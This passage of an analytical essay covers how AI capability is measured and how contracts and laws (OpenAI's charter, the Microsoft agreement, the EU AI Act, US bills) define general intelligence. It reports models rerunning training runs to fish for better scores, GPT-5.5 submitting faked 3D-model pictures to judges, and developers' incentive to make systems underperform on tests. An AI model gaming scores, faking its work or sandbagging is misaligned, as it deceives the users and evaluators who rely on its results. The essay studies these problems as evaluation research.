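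Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. On Epoch's general index that November, the two models were much closer, at 174 and 169. (Epoch had put Astra at 166 in September, but its estimates shift as it adds results.)

A single underlying scale could produce this gap, even though it looks as if the abilities vary separately. Freelance projects involve many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result, so a small general improvement may greatly increase the number of acceptable projects. The gap would fit a single scale if five points on Epoch's index multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6. Claude Opus 5.5 provides a little support for this explanation, because it also scored about 21% on the freelance projects and had shared the top of Epoch's index with Astra in October (Mantell and Stewart,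 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). To show that Fable 5.2 has a particular strength in freelance work, researchers would have to find that it did better than its general score predicts.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

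To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple version is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a little under 7 hours, and 70% of the time on tasks of 11.5 hours.

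Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours for the freelance projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), yet Fable 5.2 completed only 41% of them to a professional standard. We can compare this only roughly with the 27-hour horizon, because some projects took far longer and the reviewers' standard differs from METR's. But *AI打工大排行* also reports that the scale's assumption, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, holds for programming and fails for freelance projects. We can therefore learn a good deal about software tasks from a 27-hour horizon, but we can't apply it to architecture or video editing.

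### Inventing a training method

AI research requires ideas as well as programming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test both together. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

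On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from chance, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

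Both models were excellent programmers, so these results are a reason not to infer research ability from programming ability. But the results concern only one research problem, and a model that can't invent a training method might still speed up the work of people who can. A poor score on this test therefore doesn't prove that AI isn't accelerating a company's research.

### What a test measures

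Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes or price their insurance, not about its score on a mathematics benchmark in itself.

The Epoch experiment shows that the same test can measure different abilities in different models. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. The published paper was probably in its training data, and the model searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Its score is therefore mostly evidence of memory, whereas Sol's was evidence of its ability to invent.

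Two tests of the same named ability can also give different results. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, each of which required running code of the attacker's choosing, but it never managed to run such code on the 41 browser flaws. The tests used different software and may have given K3 different amounts of help. K3 also completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so its failure on the browser flaws did not mean it was harmless. The simulated network had no active defenders, which is also true of some small businesses.

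A test may rank models correctly and still be useless for setting a threshold. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the costly human reviewers of freelance projects with AI judges. According to 新智元, the AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model.

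Developers often provide little evidence that their benchmarks are valid. Zhu reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Just 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Mantell and Stewart report that in its October reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four others.

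Researchers can look for evidence of validity in how scores correlate or in how well they predict other results. Zhu's results for the benchmarks of paid work show that the two kinds of evidence can conflict, so Zhu recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid specify which kind supports the claim. For safety, prediction matters more, because a company needs to know what a model will do outside the test.

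### Which tests to run

An essentialist would spend most of the testing budget on measuring the one underlying property and use a few tests of particular dangers as checks. Evaluators could check the measure by comparing results from separate sets of tests, as psychologists did with the Dutch seamen. Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with this approach because it was much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. An essentialist could answer that popular benchmarks measure the property poorly, but would then have to find a better measure before relying on it.

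If the causal version of the cluster account is right, evaluators should most often test the abilities that support others. The Kimi results suggest that programming supports hacking, so evaluators should test a model's hacking again after its programming improves a lot, even if the developer has removed security material from the training data.

Slater's version requires evaluators to keep checking their predictions, but not to know the causes. Before each danger test, they could write down the score they predict from the general index. If r is 0.8 and the normal model is right, about 95% of results should fall within 1.2 standard deviations of the predicted score. Frequent larger misses would be a reason to stop using the index for that danger, and a major change in training methods would be a reason to start a new record of predictions and results.

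Someone who thinks abilities fall into many real groupings would build a separate index for each purpose. UK AISI and CAISI do this for hacking by combining results from several tests into one score. K3's score had an unusually wide margin of error because it was based on the browser test alone.

A strict conventionalist would avoid these inferences and test every danger directly. This is the safest way to handle known dangers, but it is expensive and misses unknown ones. In practice, a general score is enough to justify skipping most tests on clearly weak, ordinary models. The most advanced models and deliberately specialised ones need direct tests, whichever account of kinds is right.

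### Removing and adding abilities

Developers can check whether one ability depends on another by training two copies of a model that differ in only one respect and running every test on both. The table gives the results to expect under simple versions of three explanations.

| Explanation | Extra training on one narrow skill | A change to a suspected common cause, such as model size |
|---|---|---|
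| One common cause | Only that skill improves | Every skill improves, to the extent that it depends on the cause |
| Abilities that support one another | Skills that depend on it also improve | Skills improve directly and through one another |
| Separate abilities | Only that skill improves | Skills improve only where the change affects them separately |

Extra training on one narrow skill can't show whether skills share a common cause or depend on separate abilities, because in either case only that skill would be expected to improve. Researchers would also have to change the suspected common cause. Even then, if every skill improved, the change might have helped many separate abilities at once. The evidence for a common cause would be stronger if several different ways of changing it improved all the skills in the same proportions each time.

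Moonshot's comparison is part of such an experiment. To complete it, researchers would need both versions' scores on ordinary programming, mathematics and biology. If removing the security material lowered only the hacking score, a developer could reduce that danger with little loss of other abilities. If the programming score fell too, the two abilities would be harder to separate, and companies would have a commercial reason to leave the material in.

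A better design would compare four models, one trained on security material, one given extra general programming practice, one given both, and one given neither. Suppose programming practice alone raised the hacking score from 33% to 75%, while security material alone raised it only to 45%. Programming would then be the more useful early warning. If neither did much alone but the two together raised the score to 90%, evaluators would need to watch for the combination.

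Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the human researchers' paper, so the model no longer needed to think of the idea. Fable 5 still did not match the paper's results, which suggests that carrying out research was also an obstacle. An average score for "AI research" would not have shown this.

Training several versions of a leading model would be very expensive, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. But developers could still learn a lot by comparing versions they already make during training, as Moonshot did.

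Moonshot AI said it would release K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for download by 4 November 2026. Outsiders could then try to reverse the company's intervention by training the model on security material, and measure how much training it takes to raise the hacking score from 81% back to 90.5%. If a small amount were enough, safety assessors should treat the released model as nearly as dangerous as the version Moonshot held back.

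## General intelligence in contracts and law

A definition of general intelligence in a contract or statute binds even people who would have preferred a different one, and someone eventually has to decide whether a particular system meets it. A company's own capability thresholds are easier to change, since the company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI relies on this definition when it promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

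OpenAI has not always used the same definition. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could be smarter than people in general and still outperform them at less than half of paid work, for instance because it could not do manual work.

The share of work that a system does better than people is also hard to measure. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure it without putting the system to work, and what happens if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. "Most" is ambiguous too, because a system might outperform people in 60 of 100 occupations that together account for only 40% of wages.

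Under the charter's definition, a change in prices can stop a system from being an AGI even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose all the work in an economy is worth 100 a year, and a new system outperforms people at work worth 60. It is an AGI by the charter's definition. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 80%, so it is now worth 12, while the rest is still worth 40. The system now outperforms people at only 12/52, or 23%, of economically valuable work, so it is no longer an AGI. A contract could avoid this by fixing prices at the level of a particular year, but only if its drafters anticipated the problem.

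### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, on terms that would end its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI almost word for word as the charter does, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

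*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report from The Information that the companies added a financial test to their agreement in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are much easier to measure than general intelligence, although judging whether a system can generate them in future still requires some forecasting.

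In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. It could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The contractual definition stayed the same, as OpenAI confirmed in February 2026, so two panellists could have agreed about all of a model's test results and still disagreed about what counts as "most" work.

The heads of the two companies were already applying different standards. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% growth in the world economy. OpenAI was also paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would end once the panel verified AGI.

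In April 2026, the companies replaced the trigger with dates, in terms that OpenAI (2026) set out.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes |

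The Decoder and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published that month focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. In September, OpenAI's president spoke of the start of the AGI era. The partnership's terms no longer depended on whether this was true, although five months earlier a formal declaration of AGI could have put a fifth of the company's revenue in dispute.

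Even a perfectly clear definition of AGI would have left both companies unsure when the payments would stop. That alone is a good reason to prefer a date, so choosing one doesn't prove that nobody can define AGI well enough for a contract.

### General-purpose models in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not define AGI. Article 3(63), which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in *General-purpose AI models*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems or applications. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The article does not quantify "significant", "competently" or "wide".

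The European Commission supplied a number in its guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that this is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. As a rule of thumb,

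C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. With a billion parameters, a model reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

If developers trained the same model on 10 trillion tokens, they would use 6 × 10²² operations and fall short of the threshold. Yet Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, suggests treating models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it may not qualify if it has a narrow use, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would give the final interpretation of the Act.

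Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², a tenth of the final figure. Raising it mainly meant that fewer models would qualify by default, and was not based on any new finding about where generality begins. The Commission could have listed tasks or abilities instead, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that it preferred a single threshold that companies can estimate.

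In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked out how regulators could test for generality directly. Their study for the Commission's research centre lists 14 abilities, drawn partly from CHC theory, and reduces them to four domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and attention and search. A regulator would then have to combine the four domain scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, and the pass mark is 0.5. Its ordinary average is 0.7, its geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 0.52, and its harmonic mean, which low scores reduce the most, is 0.3. The model is general-purpose by the first two methods but not the third. Burden and colleagues leave the method and the pass mark to policymakers, and think both should change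 over time.

### Systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing them for serious dangers and reporting incidents. Under Article 51 (July 2026 version, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 110 billion parameters to reach that threshold. A company that expects to exceed the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation.

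The European Commission's *Recital 111* justifies this on the grounds that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. This assumes that general capability is something like a natural quantity and that danger rises with it. The recital also requires thresholds to be "strong predictors of generality", of capabilities and of risk, which means they have to be projectible.

A fixed number of training operations can't remain a strong predictor of a model's abilities for long. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked example. After three years, developers can match the abilities of an old 10²⁵ model with 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, so models as dangerous as those once above the threshold now fall below it. If the leading models use 10²⁷ operations by then, a model just above the threshold has used only about 1% as much and is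 probably far less advanced. The threshold is then too high to cover all models at a fixed level of danger, and too low to fit the Act's definition, which depends on what the most advanced models can do.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line. The copy of Annex XIII on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
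- the computation used, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it has;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
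- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight these criteria. The last two have little to do with intelligence, but they make sense in a law about harm, because a mediocre model with a serious flaw can do a lot of damage if millions of people rely on it.

In another study for the research centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer a way to measure high-impact capabilities without counting operations. They would run models on several benchmarks, weight the scores using principal components, and compare the total with that of a reference model. They rely on an earlier finding that three components explain 97% of the variance in models' benchmark results. Their example uses GPT-4o as the reference, but they would leave that choice to the authorities and update the whole method every six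 months.

To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues would also end the process early for a model that did badly on individual benchmarks. This is reasonable for ordinary models, but it would exempt the kind of specialised system that a general score underestimates from further assessment. They acknowledge a related limit, which is that programming benchmarks would be no use for assessing abilities in biology.

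### American definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for general use, if their training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

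New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June also covered distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these laws. OpenAI uses the legal thresholds to decide which models the framework covers, whereas its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. OpenAI then grades hacking, weapons and loss of control separately, with three tiers for each. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, which reduces the harm from an unclear threshold.

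General ability appears again in the tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model has about the same impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and at the third it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Breadth may belong in them, because a system would probably need many abilities at once to escape human control, while designing a pathogen might need only a few.

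The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further and defines artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system must operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people's cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could evade human control. The bill still uses a count of operations to decide which systems its testing programme covers, and the programme applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶.

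Three newer proposals were before Congress in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article, each would create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An evaluation is a much closer proxy for danger than a count of operations, but it can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator enforcing such a limit would have the same problem measuring progress that Anthropic has had with its research threshold.

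None of these definitions mentions natural kinds, so the second column of the table is an interpretation.

| Definition | Closest account of kinds | Proxy | A system it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Conventional, for an economic purpose | Share of economically valuable work | Misses a system that outdoes every scientist, if most paid work is physical |
| Profit test in the Microsoft agreement | Pure stipulation | About $100 billion in potential profits | Includes a program that only chooses advertisements, if it could earn enough |
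| EU general-purpose model | Cluster, since no single task is essential | 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video | Includes by default a large model that can only turn text into pictures |
| EU systemic risk | Natural quantity | 10²⁵ operations | Misses a small model with intensive training in hacking, unless the Commission designates it |
| Annex XIII | Conventional, with several purposes | Seven criteria without weights | Could include a very popular homework helper with ordinary abilities |
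| California and New York | Conventional, tied to a level of harm | 10²⁶ operations | Misses a cheaper model that is just as dangerous |
| Federal superintelligence bill | Essentialist in form, since every feature is necessary | Human performance in most domains, with autonomy and self-modification | Misses a system that outdoes people at everything but can't change itself |

### The case for a plain line

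A conventionalist would model AI law on the voting age, which is 18 in most countries. Officials can easily check a date of birth, voters can't dispute it, and a legislature can change the age without learning anything new about political judgement.

Other industries have learned to tie payments to events that are easy to verify. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. A vaguely worded bond led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved to triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often make later payments depend on whether the US drug regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

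A count of operations has some of the same advantages. A company can estimate it before training ends, which gives it time to prepare safeguards. The EU guidelines accept estimates within 30%, which leaves some doubt near the threshold, but far less than a test of "significant generality" would.

However, AI developers choose how much computing they use, unlike bondholders, who can't change the wind, or teenagers, who can't change their date of birth. This would do little harm if developers could stay below the computing threshold only by building weaker models. But the EU guidelines exclude computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data. A developer could therefore train a small model on public text produced by a much larger one, gain some of the larger model's ability, and not count the operations that produced the text.

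The rule for modified models leaves another gap. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Intensive training on hacking could make a model much more dangerous with far less computing than that.

Tests of ability can be gamed in a different way, because a developer hoping to avoid regulation has an incentive to make its system fail. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore include measures against deliberate underperformance. Hiding a training run that used a whole data centre may be harder than producing a poor test result.

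Ageing is the more serious weakness, because it happens even if everyone is honest. The EU and California have both provided for revision, and the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. Yet the July 2026 text still has the 10²⁵ figure that the Act contained when it entered into force two years earlier. A revisable threshold works well only if someone keeps checking whether it still separates the models that need safeguards from those that don't, which is a factual question that a legislature can't settle by stipulation.

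### Whose work counts

Definitions of AGI also contain choices about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that people who define AGI often present political and ethical choices as technical ones. The charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work, so it fully counts a nanny's paid care for a child but gives the same care from a parent no weight unless someone assigns it a price. A definition based on exam-style benchmarks favours the skills that schools reward, much as intelligence tests did with the children of Usenge.

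A larger group that includes the same three researchers went further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They recommend that researchers pursue more specific goals, accept that several can be worthwhile, and involve more people in choosing them.

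This criticism applies more strongly to a company's mission than to a statute, because legislators are supposed to make value judgements, in public and subject to elections. California's law makes some of those judgements explicit in its harm thresholds. The criticism is still a good reason for legislators not to borrow a company's definition of AGI, because they would also adopt the company's view of which work counts.

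### What each account would have legislators write

An essentialist would want a short law that names the property underlying general intelligence and applies every safeguard to systems that have it. Nobody has identified that property, so legislators would have to leave its definition to a regulator or use training computation as a proxy in the meantime. The EU has done something close to the latter with its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

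Someone who thinks general intelligence is a natural quantity should want the law to refer to a measured score, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and to require consistent results from several independent sets of tests before a score has legal effect.

A cluster theorist in Boyd's tradition would list abilities and regulate any system that has many of them, even if it lacks some. The federal superintelligence bill could follow this approach by requiring only two of its three features. Because causes hold the cluster together, the law should also require new tests when a developer greatly improves an ability that supports others, such as programming, even if the improvement took little computing.

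Slater's version suggests a clause, found in few statutes, requiring the regulator to publish, perhaps every six months, how well the legal threshold had predicted the results of direct tests. The threshold would lapse if its predictive accuracy fell below a stated standard. This would make the requirement for "strong predictors" in Recital 111 binding.

Those who accept many real groupings would drop general intelligence as a condition for regulation and write separate provisions for each danger. Under EU and Californian law, a model has to be general before the strictest rules can apply. A model trained only on biological sequences could be exceptionally good at designing pathogens and still fall outside both laws, although Annex XIII mentions such sequences. A provision about help with biological weapons would cover that model even if it could do nothing else.

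A conventionalist would start from a level of harm that the public won't accept, base a threshold on whichever sign of that harm is easiest to measure, and give the threshold an expiry date so that legislators have to defend or replace it. Until then, companies would know exactly whether the threshold applied to them. The expiry date should be early because, at the rate of improvement in Anthropic's example, developers would need only a third as much computing power to build an equally capable model a year later.
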